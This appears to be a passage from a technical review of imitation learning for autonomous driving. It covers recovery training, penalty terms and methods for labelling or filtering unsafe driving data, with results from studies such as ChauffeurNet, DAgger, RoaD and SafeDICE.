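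De Haan and colleagues tried a more systematic remedy. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, which gives 2ⁿ possible policies for n inputs, and then looked for the policy that used only true causes. They did this either by asking the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagreed most, or by letting the candidates drive and comparing their total rewards. The first method uses only correct actions, while the second also gives low scores to bad driving. Both expert answers and negative feedback can therefore expose a false cue.

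Feedback on good and bad behaviour does not always work, either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned a measure of good behaviour from many comparisons between pairs of trajectories, but the measure still depended on the wrong causes. The same could happen with crash labels. If the brake light is off in most of the clips marked as crashes, a network may learn to associate the crash label with the unlit brake light rather than the approaching car.

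### How much more safe driving helps

The strongest evidence from large datasets in favour of safe data comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, excluding all autonomous miles. The models learn to predict the movements of the car and surrounding road users as a sequence of discrete tokens, using the same kind of logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. As the models, data and computing power grew, the loss fell predictably and closed-loop performance in simulation improved.

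This is good evidence that imitating careful drivers keeps improving policies at a scale few others can reach. But Baniodeh and colleagues increased model size and data together, so the gain cannot be attributed to the data alone. We can also learn little from the result about errors in reading camera images, because the models receive the positions of road users and the road layout already worked out. And since the study has no matching policy trained with unsafe actions, it does not show that safe data are sufficient.

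Three smaller studies found that closed-loop gains slow down or stop. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based policies at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The distance between the predicted and the human path kept shrinking with more data, although they estimated that one network would need about 273,000 more hours to reduce its endpoint error by a further 5%. In closed-loop simulation, the distance a car drove before leaving the road levelled off at 256 hours of training data, at about 1 kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 kilometres per hour.

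The two test scenarios were motorways with very little traffic, so the cars were failing at lane keeping. Naumann and colleagues attributed the plateau partly to distribution shift and suggested adding recovery examples. Labels on collisions with other vehicles would probably not have helped much with a car that drifts off an almost empty motorway. The difference between real and simulated images may also have contributed, although changing the training images to reduce that difference didn't remove the plateau.

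Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, went from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest set amounting to about 30,000 hours. For the average distance from the human path, they fitted the curve

$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

where Y is the normalised error and X the number of demonstrations. Each doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by about 12%. Closed-loop scores did not follow such a curve. Safety improved quickly at first and then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

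Part of the gap between the open-loop and closed-loop results may come from the distance measure. *Making Progress Measurable* (KE:SAI, 2026) notes that a car that stays in its lane but drives at a different speed from the human can score worse than one that swerves off the road. Zheng and colleagues also used different scenes for the two tests, so the two curves aren't strictly comparable.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that their behavioural cloning policy's closed-loop performance stopped improving much after about 20,000 nine-second training scenes, or 50 hours. To find out what the policy represented before a crash, they trained simple classifiers to predict the future positions of nearby vehicles from its activations. The vehicle the policy was about to hit stood out clearly only in the last ten steps, or one second at the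 dataset's sampling rate.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards from its own simulated driving, collided much less often. When it did collide, the other vehicle again stood out mainly in the last second. Jeon and colleagues analysed episodes that ended in a collision, and a policy that anticipates danger early will usually avoid one. Late recognition is therefore to be expected in this sample, even if the policy usually anticipates danger well. This makes the finding weak evidence that rewards reduce crashes without teaching a policy to anticipate them.

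Another of their tests gives more direct evidence of a misleading correlation. When they removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, the policies left the road more often. Most of the training scenes contain several vehicles, and the policies had apparently come to rely on their presence. The effect shrank with more data, so additional safe driving reduced their reliance on a false cue, unlike in Codevilla and colleagues' experiment. This may be because 100 hours in one small simulated town add much less variety than thousands of new real scenes.

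None of these four studies isolates the effect of rare dangerous scenes. Zheng and colleagues come closest. They picked two rare types of scene in which their policy did badly and changed how often these appeared, while holding the total amount of data fixed. Both types apparently involve moves between main roads and side roads. Doubling the number of these scenes reduced the error by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it reduced the error by 22.8% to 32.9%. This shows that a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen demonstrations can improve a policy more than a general increase in data. But they did not select the scenes for danger, and they measured only the distance from the human path. A direct test would vary the number of near misses in the training data that a driver handled well, and count collisions in closed loop.

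### A strong policy from human driving alone

KE:SAI's recipe, published on 2 November 2026, is the best practical argument for training on safe data. Its policy has 68 million parameters and trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors. KE:SAI reports that the policy outperforms NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator built from recorded drives. NVIDIA says Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters, about 150 times as many. KE:SAI also reports that Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours of curated data, while its own policy trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings.

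The training has three stages, and KE:SAI designed their order to prevent shortcuts:

1. In pretraining, the network learns to locate road users and map the road from camera images. It doesn't receive the car's speed, so it cannot simply extend the current motion.
2. In midtraining, KE:SAI adds a planner that knows the speed and learns to reproduce human driving. It has no route points to follow yet.
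3. In posttraining, the planner also receives points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route, while the image network stays fixed. KE:SAI hides each point 91% of the time, so about 75% of the samples contain none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) and the planner still has to use the images.

The last precaution deals with a second shortcut, in which a policy steers towards a route point even if that point is off the road. The planner also learns a distribution over paths, so at a fork it can choose one branch instead of averaging the two.

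KE:SAI describes the training as "only imitation of human driving". This is true of driving decisions, since none of the three stages uses rewards, collision penalties or rejected trajectories. The third stage is called "post-training", which can mislead because in this field the term often means training with those signals. But the first stage relies on labels for objects and road areas, so the policy did not learn from human trajectories alone. The recordings show ordinary human driving, and KE:SAI does not claim that every near miss was removed from them.

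The result shows that a policy can improve a great deal when its developers deal with misleading correlations, and that a shortage of unsafe examples was not the main limit on earlier imitation policies. It doesn't rule out a benefit from grading unsafe actions. The policies in the AlpaSim comparison differ in size, data and design, and KE:SAI trained on about 7 hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped it handle the look of the simulated images. The comparison also doesn't include NVIDIA's newest model, since NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) listed Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor to Alpamayo 1.5, in August.

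KE:SAI also says that the policy performs on par with the best published ones across six benchmarks, but the comparison covers only policies trained by imitation, without closed-loop fine-tuning. Some of KE:SAI's own researchers, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, write in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planners based on rules or imitation work well in regular driving but struggle in new kinds of scenarios. They train theirs by reinforcement learning in simulation instead. Because KE:SAI has released its data pipeline, code and weights, other researchers can add graded unsafe actions to the same training method and measure their effect.

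## Teaching recovery from dangerous positions

Careful drivers rarely get into dangerous positions, so developers have to produce most recovery examples themselves. They can alter recorded images or paths, have an expert correct the policy as it drives, or guide the policy's own runs. Human drivers can also swerve on purpose, but then someone has to score their actions so that the policy doesn't copy the swerve.

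### Shifted camera images

Teaching recovery from dangerous positions is nearly as old as learned driving. Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, shifted and rotated road images in software to make the vehicle appear out of position, and changed the steering direction to match.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2016) used extra cameras to help teach recovery. The first version had three GoPro cameras, according to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the project. The left camera shows roughly what the centre camera would show if the car were further left in its lane. Bojarski and colleagues therefore trained the network on the side images as if they came from the centre camera, and replaced the human's steering with a command that would return the car to the correct position and heading within two seconds.

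Suppose the car is driving along a straight road at 20 metres per second and the image makes it look half a metre too far left. The human's steering command is zero, but the corrected command must bring the car back to the centre line over 40 metres. A single arc that does this has a radius of about 1,600 metres (40² / (2 × 0.5)), so the new label is a very slight turn to the right. A real return also has to straighten the car at the end.

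For other shifts, and for all rotations, Bojarski and colleagues warped the image from the nearest camera as if everything below the horizon were flat ground. This distorts cars, poles and trees. The team found the distortion tolerable in training, but it increased with larger shifts.

After training on data from about 72 hours of driving, the network steered the car for roughly 98% of a typical drive, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues state that a car trained only on the human's driving would slowly drift off the road, but they don't report a comparison with a network trained without the shifted images. The network controlled only the steering, so the result covers lane keeping but not collisions in traffic.

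### Correcting the policy as it drives

Random shifts cover the errors that a developer expects, and a trained policy may make different ones. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", finds them by letting the policy drive. Ross and colleagues give the procedure as follows:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the situations it reaches.
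3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation data.

The expert can share the driving in early rounds, because a poor policy reaches many situations that a better one will never encounter. But Ross and colleagues often got the best results when the policy drove alone from the second round on. DAgger's linear error bound depends on an expert who can quickly repair mistakes.

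Labelling in step 3 is awkward for a human expert. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) notes that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, which makes their labels worse, and that constant labelling is exhausting. On a real road, letting the policy drive in step 2 could also end in a crash.

SafeDAgger adds a second network, trained to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from a reference driver's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the reference driver takes over, and only these moments go into the new training data. The policy can therefore learn from difficult situations without crashing first.

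Zhang and Cho tested this in TORCS, a car racing simulator, with a rule-based reference driver that knew the positions of the other cars. After three rounds, the policy drove without leaving the road or hitting anything on three test tracks, for up to three laps each. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of added examples. Even the initial policy, trained only on recordings of the reference driver, drove perfectly when that driver could take over, which it did 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

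SafeDAgger uses takeovers only to select which moments to record, not as negative feedback. The policy then learns from the reference driver's actions by ordinary behavioural cloning. The second network does learn from the policy's errors, but Zhang and Cho define safety narrowly, measuring disagreement in steering and ignoring the brake. By that measure, a policy that drives straight at a slower car can count as safe if the reference driver would brake without steering.

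If the expert takes over early, the data will also contain few serious emergencies. That doesn't matter while the expert is available, but a policy that later drives alone may go past the point where the expert always took over. If the expert waits longer, it may be too late to prevent a crash. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that some of the states a policy reaches are harder to recover from than others, and that corrections in these states can be noisy.

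*RoG-DAgger* (2026) triggers the expert while recovery is still possible. It also aligns the expert's field of view with the policy's, which should reduce the number of corrections that depend on something outside the policy's view. In the CARLA simulator, the method improved the closed-loop driving of an existing policy, SimLingo, especially on long routes and in unfamiliar conditions. However, its forecasts assume that other road users won't react to the car for a short time, and it relies on a simulator to explore the policy's mistakes.

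### Separating recovery from penalties

The most informative early experiment is Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which trained a policy on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The paper describes this as 30 million examples, but its more detailed count is 26 million, which matches one example every 0.2 seconds. A separate system gave the policy a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights, the route and the surrounding road users, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. Even so, when trained by pure imitation, the policy got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it, when it could have passed.

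Bansal and colleagues created disturbed versions of the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of each path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and changed the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth curve through the three points to show the policy how to return to the original path, and discarded curves that were too sharp to drive. Each disturbed example had a tenth of the weight of a real one, so that the policy would not learn to produce the disturbances itself.

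The fitting procedure doesn't avoid obstacles, so some of the new paths hit other cars or leave the road. Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept these paths. The disturbed data therefore contain both recovery examples and unsafe actions, and a policy trained on them with an imitation loss alone learns to copy both.

To discourage the unsafe ones, Bansal and colleagues added penalties to the loss. The penalty for collisions at step $k$ of the plan is

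$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_x\sum_y B_k(x,y)\,Obj_k(x,y)$$

where $B_k(x,y)$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover a given pixel of the drawing, and $Obj_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. The drawing is 400 pixels wide and 400 high (W and H), and each pixel covers 20 by 20 centimetres. Suppose the policy assigns a 50% chance to each of ten pixels that a parked car occupies. The sum is 5. If the policy moves its plan to the left until those chances fall to 10%, the sum drops to 1 and the penalty falls by four-fifths. A second penalty works in the same way for pixels outside the road.

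These penalties have little effect when the training data contains only careful driving. The human's path never overlaps another car, so once the policy predicts something close to that path, the penalty is almost zero. The disturbed paths keep the penalty active throughout training.

When a disturbed path hits a parked car, the two parts of the loss conflict, because the imitation loss rewards the policy for following the path and the penalty pushes it away. To weaken the imitation loss, Bansal and colleagues tried halving its weight everywhere and, separately, switching it off at random for half of the examples.

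They compared five policies in closed-loop simulation, with 20 runs of each test. In the first test the car had to pass a parked vehicle, in the second it started off-centre and at an angle before a bend, and in the third it approached a slower car. The table gives the number of failed runs, with the number of collisions in brackets where this was counted.

| Training | Parked car | Recovery before a bend | Slow car ahead |
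|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 16 (10) | 20 | 5 (0) |
| Disturbed paths added | 9 (9) | 10 | 1 (1) |
| Disturbed paths and penalties | 12 (12) | 10 | 1 (1) |
| The same, imitation at half weight | 9 (9) | 0 | 0 (0) |
| The same, imitation off for half of examples | 2 (2) | 0 | 3 (1) |

Disturbed paths alone cut total failures from 41 to 20 in 60 runs. They clearly taught recovery, since the policy trained without them never recovered, while the one trained with them recovered in the half of the runs with lower starting speeds. But collisions with the parked car only fell from 10 to 9. The improvement in the parked-car test came from the six runs in which the car had previously got stuck.

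Adding the penalties while keeping the imitation loss at full weight didn't help either. There were three more collisions in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Collisions fell from 12 to 2 only when training switched off the imitation loss for half of the examples, which let the penalties override the copied path. This is fairly good evidence that negative feedback can prevent collisions that recovery training does not.

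The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. The policy trained on disturbed paths without penalties was also copying some collisions, though at low weight, and these may have caused some of its nine crashes. A fairer version of recovery training would use only safe recoveries. Besides penalties for unsafe driving, the added losses included a term that holds the car to the shape of the target path, which may partly explain the perfect recovery scores, and extra tasks such as predicting where other road users will go. Bansal and colleagues did not test penalties without disturbed paths or report repeated training runs.

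The policy with the fewest parked-car collisions had two, which may be close to the minimum because the car started some runs too fast for any driver to pass safely. That policy was not the best at following a slow car. At the highest closing speeds, it steered out to pass and grazed the left edge of the road. All five policies handled stop signs, red lights and simple lane following, where imitation alone was enough.

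Bansal and colleagues also ran the final version in a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns. They considered it a step forward but not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

### Learning from the policy's own good runs

ChauffeurNet could use disturbed paths because its input is a drawing of the scene, which is easy to redraw from a new position. Camera images are harder to recreate this way, but simulators that reconstruct real scenes can now render them. In *RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025), the policy produces its own additional demonstrations in such a simulator, guided by the recorded human driving.

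At each planning step, the policy proposes 64 trajectories, and the simulator executes the one closest to the human's path over the next two seconds. If even the closest is more than 3 metres away on average, the method blends it into the human's path over about three seconds. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues then train the policy to copy the resulting runs as ordinary demonstrations. The loss contains no penalties and does not use the other 63 proposals, so no examples are marked as bad.

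The starting policy had learned from 20,000 hours of human driving. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues generated three 20-second runs in each of 8,251 reconstructed scenes, about 138 hours in total. They tested the resulting policy in 920 other scenes in AlpaSim.

| Training | Kilometres between incidents | Runs with a collision or close encounter | Runs leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.44 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
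| More behavioural cloning on real recordings | 0.42 | 6.3% | 27.8% |
| Human's path, rendered in the simulator | 0.50 | 4.6% | 25.8% |
| Policy's own runs, without guidance | 0.48 | 5.8% | 25.4% |
| Policy's own runs, guided towards the human's path | 0.63 | 2.4% | 21.0% |

Collisions fell by more than half, and neither extra training nor familiarity with simulated images explains most of the drop. Training on unguided runs did not reduce collisions, so it matters that the policy copies only its better runs, meaning those closer to the human's driving. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues do not describe a separate filter for collisions. The off-road figures are high partly because only the area inside the lane markings counts as road.

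*Closed Loop Supervised Fine Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2025) presents the earlier method that RoaD builds on, which also guides a policy's runs towards recorded driving. In the paper's planning test, the method reduced collisions by 25.7% and off-road driving by 33.9%. Together with RoaD's results, this shows that closed-loop training can make a policy substantially safer without showing it what to avoid. Penalties might still improve safety further, but neither comparison includes a policy trained with them.

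One RoaD result suggests that penalties might help. A second round of guided runs and training increased the distance between incidents to 0.66 kilometres but raised the collision rate from 2.4% to 4.2%. Training for more than twice as many steps had a similar effect on collisions. A copying loss doesn't penalize collisions specifically, so they can rise while lane keeping improves. These variants had no repeated training runs, so the increase could also be due to chance.

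The human's path is also a good guide only while the car stays close to it. If the human crossed a junction just before a lorry arrived and the policy reaches it a second late, following the human's path would take the car into the lorry. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues list among the assumptions of their approach that the car stays close enough for the human's path to remain a good guide, and that the starting policy already drives reasonably well.

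*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) replaces the recorded human with a teacher that can respond to the new situation. The teacher receives the exact road layout and the positions of other vehicles, and is trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. A penalty doesn't end the simulated drive, so the teacher also learns to recover. The camera-based student then drives, and the teacher supplies a good trajectory for each situation the student reaches, as in DAgger. The student receives only correct actions, which the teacher learned partly from negative feedback.

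Da Col and colleagues compared this method with a version of RoaD on two camera-based policies, TransFuser and VaVAM, in 441 reconstructed scenes. The teacher's students had better overall scores (41.8% against 32.9% for TransFuser and 37.1% against 30.7% for VaVAM) but more at-fault collisions (23.4% against 17.1% for TransFuser and 13.5% against 11.0% for VaVAM). Penalties in the teacher's training therefore did not give the student a lower collision rate than guided runs did. Collision rates can mislead, however, because a car that makes little progress or soon leaves the road has fewer chances to hit anything. The original TransFuser had the lowest collision rate of its four versions, 10.2%, but a worse overall score than either of these two methods gave it.

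Some newer training methods combine corrections and penalties. *Lao Siji* (2026) retrains openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on its own simulated runs and keeps only the states before the first infraction. Some of these states have a corrected trajectory as a target. Others have no target, and the loss penalises the plan if it brings the car within 0.3 metres of a road edge or of another road user in its path.

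### Does recovery training distort normal driving?

A human driver seldom starts half a metre off-centre with the car turned 60 degrees. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) object that artificial corrections can contaminate the driving style the policy is supposed to learn, especially when the dataset is small. For example, a driver may keep slightly left on purpose to see past a lorry. If an artificial example shows the car in the same place and labels a return to the centre as the right action, the policy may lose this good habit.

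Acerbo and colleagues, who work at Siemens, avoided artificial corrections and added barrier terms to the imitation loss instead. Each term has the form

$$K\ln(1+e^{z}), \qquad K=1000$$

where $z$ is the distance in metres by which a point of the plan crosses a limit, such as the edge of the lane or the position of the car ahead. It is negative while the point is on the safe side. One metre inside the limit the term is about 313, at the limit 693, and one metre beyond it 1,313. Unlike ChauffeurNet's collision penalty, it pushes the plan away before any overlap occurs, so it still works when the recordings contain only safe driving.

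Acerbo and colleagues trained their policies on car-following data from a drive of about half an hour. In simulation, plain behavioural cloning drifted out of its lane within seconds, while the policy trained with barrier penalties stayed in it. The barrier policy also did better overall on a set of artificial bends, though it still broke the safety limits in some of them. These results show that penalties can help without recovery examples or recorded unsafe actions. They don't test the objection, because the study did not include a policy trained on artificial corrections for comparison.

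The usual reply is that developers can keep the corrections few or realistic. Bansal and colleagues gave disturbed examples a low weight for this reason, and DAgger and RoaD use situations that the policy reaches by itself instead of random displacements. A large collection of ordinary driving should also outweigh a modest number of corrections, so the objection is stronger for a dataset of half an hour than for one of 60 days.

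Teaching recovery does seem to make policies follow the human's path somewhat less closely. On 10,000 ordinary test examples, the final version of ChauffeurNet predicted that path less accurately than the imitation-only version, although it drove far better. The penalties and the weaker imitation loss could explain this just as well as the disturbed paths. The comparison by Da Col and colleagues is more direct. With further behavioural cloning alone, TransFuser's plans were on average 0.60 metres from the human's path over three seconds. With guided runs, the distance was 0.75 metres, while at-fault collisions fell from 26.0% to 17.1%. With the penalty-trained teacher, the distance was 1.67 metres. The extra 15 centimetres with guided runs seems small given the drop in collisions, but we can't tell from an average distance whether a passenger would notice the difference.

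## Removing bad driving from the data or keeping it with labels

Large driving datasets usually mix good and bad driving. Training a policy to copy everything teaches it the bad driving too, so the practical choice is to delete the bad parts or keep them and label them as bad. Deletion is simple, but it can discard useful examples of recovery, because drivers who get into trouble often get out of it again. Labelling keeps all the data, but a policy can learn the wrong thing from a label that only marks an action as bad.

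### Scoring a driver who swerves on purpose

Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, trained a lane-following policy on an hour of simulated driving by a human, two thirds of it deliberately imperfect. The human drove well for 20 minutes, wove from side to side for another 20, and spent the last 20 repeatedly moving to one side of the road, staying there for a while and coming back. The human controlled how far each swerve went, so the data covered bad positions without needing a half-trained policy to reach them.

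A critic then scored the actions from −1 to 1. People label steering angles badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering, as Zhang and Cho also noted, so the critic only turned a wheel in the direction the car should have steered more. The size of this correction, c, is expressed as a share of the largest one in the data. The score is 1 − c if the driver was already steering in that direction and −c if the driver was steering the other way. A driver who returns to the lane a little too slowly might need a correction of 0.3 and score 0.7, while one who steers towards the edge might score −0.3 for the same correction.

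The rule has the odd side effect of scoring some large errors above smaller ones. Returning far too weakly, with a correction of 0.9, scores 0.1, while returning slightly too sharply, with a correction of 0.2 the other way, scores −0.2.

The loss multiplies the usual squared error by the score:

$$L=f\,(\theta-\hat{\theta})^2$$

Here θ is the recorded steering angle, θ̂ is the policy's steering angle and f is the score. If f is 1, the loss is the same as in ordinary behavioural cloning. If f is 0.2, the policy copies the action weakly, and if f is negative, the loss falls as the policy moves away from the action.

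### How a negative score can make steering worse

Multiplying the squared error by a negative score pushes the policy away from the recorded action, but not necessarily toward a better one. Beck and colleagues give an example in which the recorded action is −1 with a score of −1, the best action is +1, and the policy currently predicts −2. The loss is then −1 × (−1 + 2)² = −1. If the policy moves to −3, the loss falls to −4, so training pushes it further from the best action. To reach +1, the policy would have to pass through −1, where the loss is highest. The push is also twice as strong at −3 as at −2, because the slope of a squared error grows with distance from the recorded action.

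Beck and colleagues' network can only output values from −1 to 1, so a real policy's steering would end up at full lock instead of growing without limit, but the car would still follow the lane badly.

Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because the policy tries actions near its current choice and finds out which are better. Once it stops taking a bad action, that action stops affecting training. In a fixed dataset, the bad example affects training again in every pass, even if the policy would never choose that action. The critic's correction pointed towards the better action, but the loss uses only the score and discards the direction.

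Good examples of the same situation can keep the policy's steering near the good action, but they have to outweigh the bad ones by a wide margin. Suppose one recording steers at 0 with a score of 1, and another steers at 0.2 with a negative score. If the negative score is −0.5, the loss is lowest at a steering value of −0.2, so the policy overshoots the good action. At −0.9, the minimum moves to −1.8, which is beyond full lock, and at −1 the loss has no minimum.

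Beck and colleagues tried two alternatives. In one, the push away from a bad action fades with distance from that action, as it does in some later driving methods that limit this push. In the other, a second network learned to predict the critic's score for any steering angle, and the car took the angle with the highest prediction. Both did worse than the simple loss in the first comparison. The second network seemed to base its predictions mainly on the situation rather than the steering angle, because most actions recorded in bad positions were also bad.

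Even so, the negative examples helped. Beck and colleagues measured how long the car drove before it crashed or had all four wheels off the road. They tuned the learning rate for each method, trained three policies with each and let every policy drive eight times. The policies trained with negative examples lasted over 1.5 times as long as those that copied only the positive ones, and their results varied less.

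This is a fairly direct test of labelling bad driving against deleting it, because the positive examples included the driver's returns to the lane, so the comparison policies had recovery examples too. However, policies in the tuning runs lasted only about 30 seconds, there was no traffic to avoid, and the dataset was very small, with only 20 minutes of good driving. With ten hours of good driving, the negative examples might have added much less.

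### Learning from a few marked recordings

Scoring every action takes a lot of human time. Three later methods need only a small set of recordings marked as bad, such as footage from cars that crashed, and a larger unmarked set that mixes good and bad driving. All three are offline methods, so the policy doesn't drive during training.

An obvious approach is to make the policy's behaviour as different as possible from the marked recordings. Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *SafeDICE*, point out that the usual measure of this difference has no upper limit, so training can become unstable, much as it does with the runaway steering angle. Their method, presented in 2023, subtracts the bad driving from the mixture instead. If a share α of the unmarked driving is bad, the good part is

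$$d_P=\frac{d_U-\alpha\,d_N}{1-\alpha}$$

where $d_U$, $d_N$ and $d_P$ are the frequencies of a given situation and action in the unmarked, bad and good driving.

Suppose α is 0.2, and squeezing past a parked car makes up 5% of the unmarked driving and 25% of the bad driving. The subtraction gives 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0, so squeezing past gets no weight. If passing wide makes up 30% of the unmarked driving and 10% of the bad driving, its weight rises from 30% to (0.30 − 0.2 × 0.10)/0.8 = 35%.

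Nobody knows α in practice, so SafeDICE sets it to the smallest ratio of $d_U$ to $d_N$ across all situations and actions. For the squeeze, this is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The estimate is good if bad drivers do at least one thing that good drivers almost never do. The method then adjusts the weights to account for where each action leads, and trains the policy by behavioural cloning on the weighted recordings. SafeDICE is in effect an automatic filter, because it uses the marked recordings only to determine how strongly the policy copies the unmarked ones.

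*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) also uses the marks to weight the unmarked recordings, but it first trains a network to estimate a cost for each action. Some unmarked recordings are as bad as the marked ones, so the method compares groups of recordings instead of individual ones. If 10% of the unmarked recordings are good, a random group of 8 has a 57% chance of containing at least one good recording, and a group of 128, the size used in the main tests, almost certainly contains one. The network learns to give the marked group a higher average cost than the unmarked group. The policy then copies the unmarked recordings, and each extra point of estimated cost cuts a recording's weight by a factor of about seven.

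Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six simulated control tasks, each with 50 marked and 200 unmarked recordings. In three, a robot had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit. In the other three, a simple robot had to move around hazards. None of the tasks involved driving a car on a road.

The table gives the cost, with the return (task performance) in brackets, for four of the five methods. Both are relative to a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, which has a cost of 0 and a return of 1 on this scale. "Preference weighting" learns to rank unmarked recordings above marked ones and gives higher-ranked recordings more weight when copying.

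| Task | Copy everything | SafeDICE | Preference weighting | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 (0.97) | 6.9 (0.97) | 9.3 (0.96) | 1.2 (0.99) |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 (0.87) | 142.6 (0.88) | 60.4 (0.80) | 10.2 (0.87) |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 (1.00) | 41.0 (1.01) | 25.7 (0.99) | 0.9 (0.95) |
| Circling near boundaries | 83.4 (1.08) | 65.4 (1.04) | 4.8 (0.88) | 39.2 (0.94) |
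| Reaching goals | 10.3 (1.70) | 11.1 (1.75) | 11.0 (1.59) | 5.6 (1.46) |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 (1.02) | −11.1 (1.08) | −15.1 (0.90) | −10.3 (0.95) |

SafeMIL greatly reduced the speeding cost with little or no loss of return. But on the circling task its cost was eight times that of preference weighting, and on the button task it was no safer than copying everything. SafeDICE showed no clear improvement over copying everything on four of the six tasks.

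The data were also easier to sort than real driving. Burnwal and colleagues built the unmarked set only from recordings in the top and bottom quarters for cost. Real traffic includes a lot of mediocre driving, such as following slightly too closely.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, removed this simplification and included recordings with every level of cost. OSIL also changes how the policy learns. It estimates the future cost of an action as well as the immediate one, and trains the policy to minimise

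$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))$$

averaged over the data. The first term copies the recorded actions. The second penalises the policy for the predicted future cost $Q_c$ of its own action at the start of a drive. The weight α, which here has nothing to do with the share of bad driving, rises when the policy's actions look costlier than the recorded ones.

Unlike SafeDICE and SafeMIL, OSIL therefore gives the policy direct negative feedback. It also avoids the flaw in Beck and colleagues' loss, because a policy that moves from a bad action to a worse one gets a larger penalty. This works only if the predictions are right for actions that nobody recorded.

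On the same six tasks, OSIL was nearly as safe as a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that its average advantage over the best alternative was nearly 2.8 times. They compared it with copying everything, SafeDICE and two other weighting methods, but not with SafeMIL. SafeDICE again performed much like copying everything on most tasks, which they attribute to its assumption that each unmarked recording is either clearly good or clearly bad.

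### Tests that involve driving

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, compared methods on nine tasks in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They labelled ten recordings as safe but possibly slow, and ten as high-scoring but possibly unsafe, and left the rest unlabelled. DexDICE trains a classifier to recognise the safe drivers' actions, with a threshold that rejects about 1% of them, and then imitates the high-scoring drivers as closely as it can within those limits.

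In the table, a return of 1 is the best possible and a cost above 1 exceeds the safety limit. The two offline reinforcement learning methods, CDT and TraC, used rewards and costs estimated from the same marks.

| Training | Return | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the high-scoring recordings | 0.76 | 1.68 | 1 of 9 |
| Copy only actions that pass the safety filter | 0.25 | 0.50 | 8 of 9 |
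| Copy only actions that pass both filters | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | 0.23 | 0.04 | 9 of 9 |
| TraC | 0.23 | 0.04 | 9 of 9 |
| Match the high-scoring and the safe drivers | 0.33 | 0.28 | 9 of 9 |
| DexDICE | 0.50 | 0.69 | 7 of 9 |

Filtering the data for safety worked, but the resulting policy performed poorly. DexDICE doubled that policy's return but exceeded the safety limit on one more task. DexDICE and the method that matches both groups of drivers each had the best return among safe methods, or tied for it, on five of the nine tasks, so DexDICE isn't clearly better.

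Filtering more strictly, by keeping only actions that passed both filters, made the policy unsafe on every task. This may be because the few remaining actions came from situations too scattered for the policy to learn what to do in between.

Seo and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. A policy that copied only ten cautious human runs reached the goal in eight of ten trials, took 36 seconds on average and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. DexDICE succeeded in all ten, took 16.9 seconds and never came too close. Because DexDICE used all 114 recorded runs and the cautious policy used only ten, the result is weak evidence against training on a large dataset of only safe runs.

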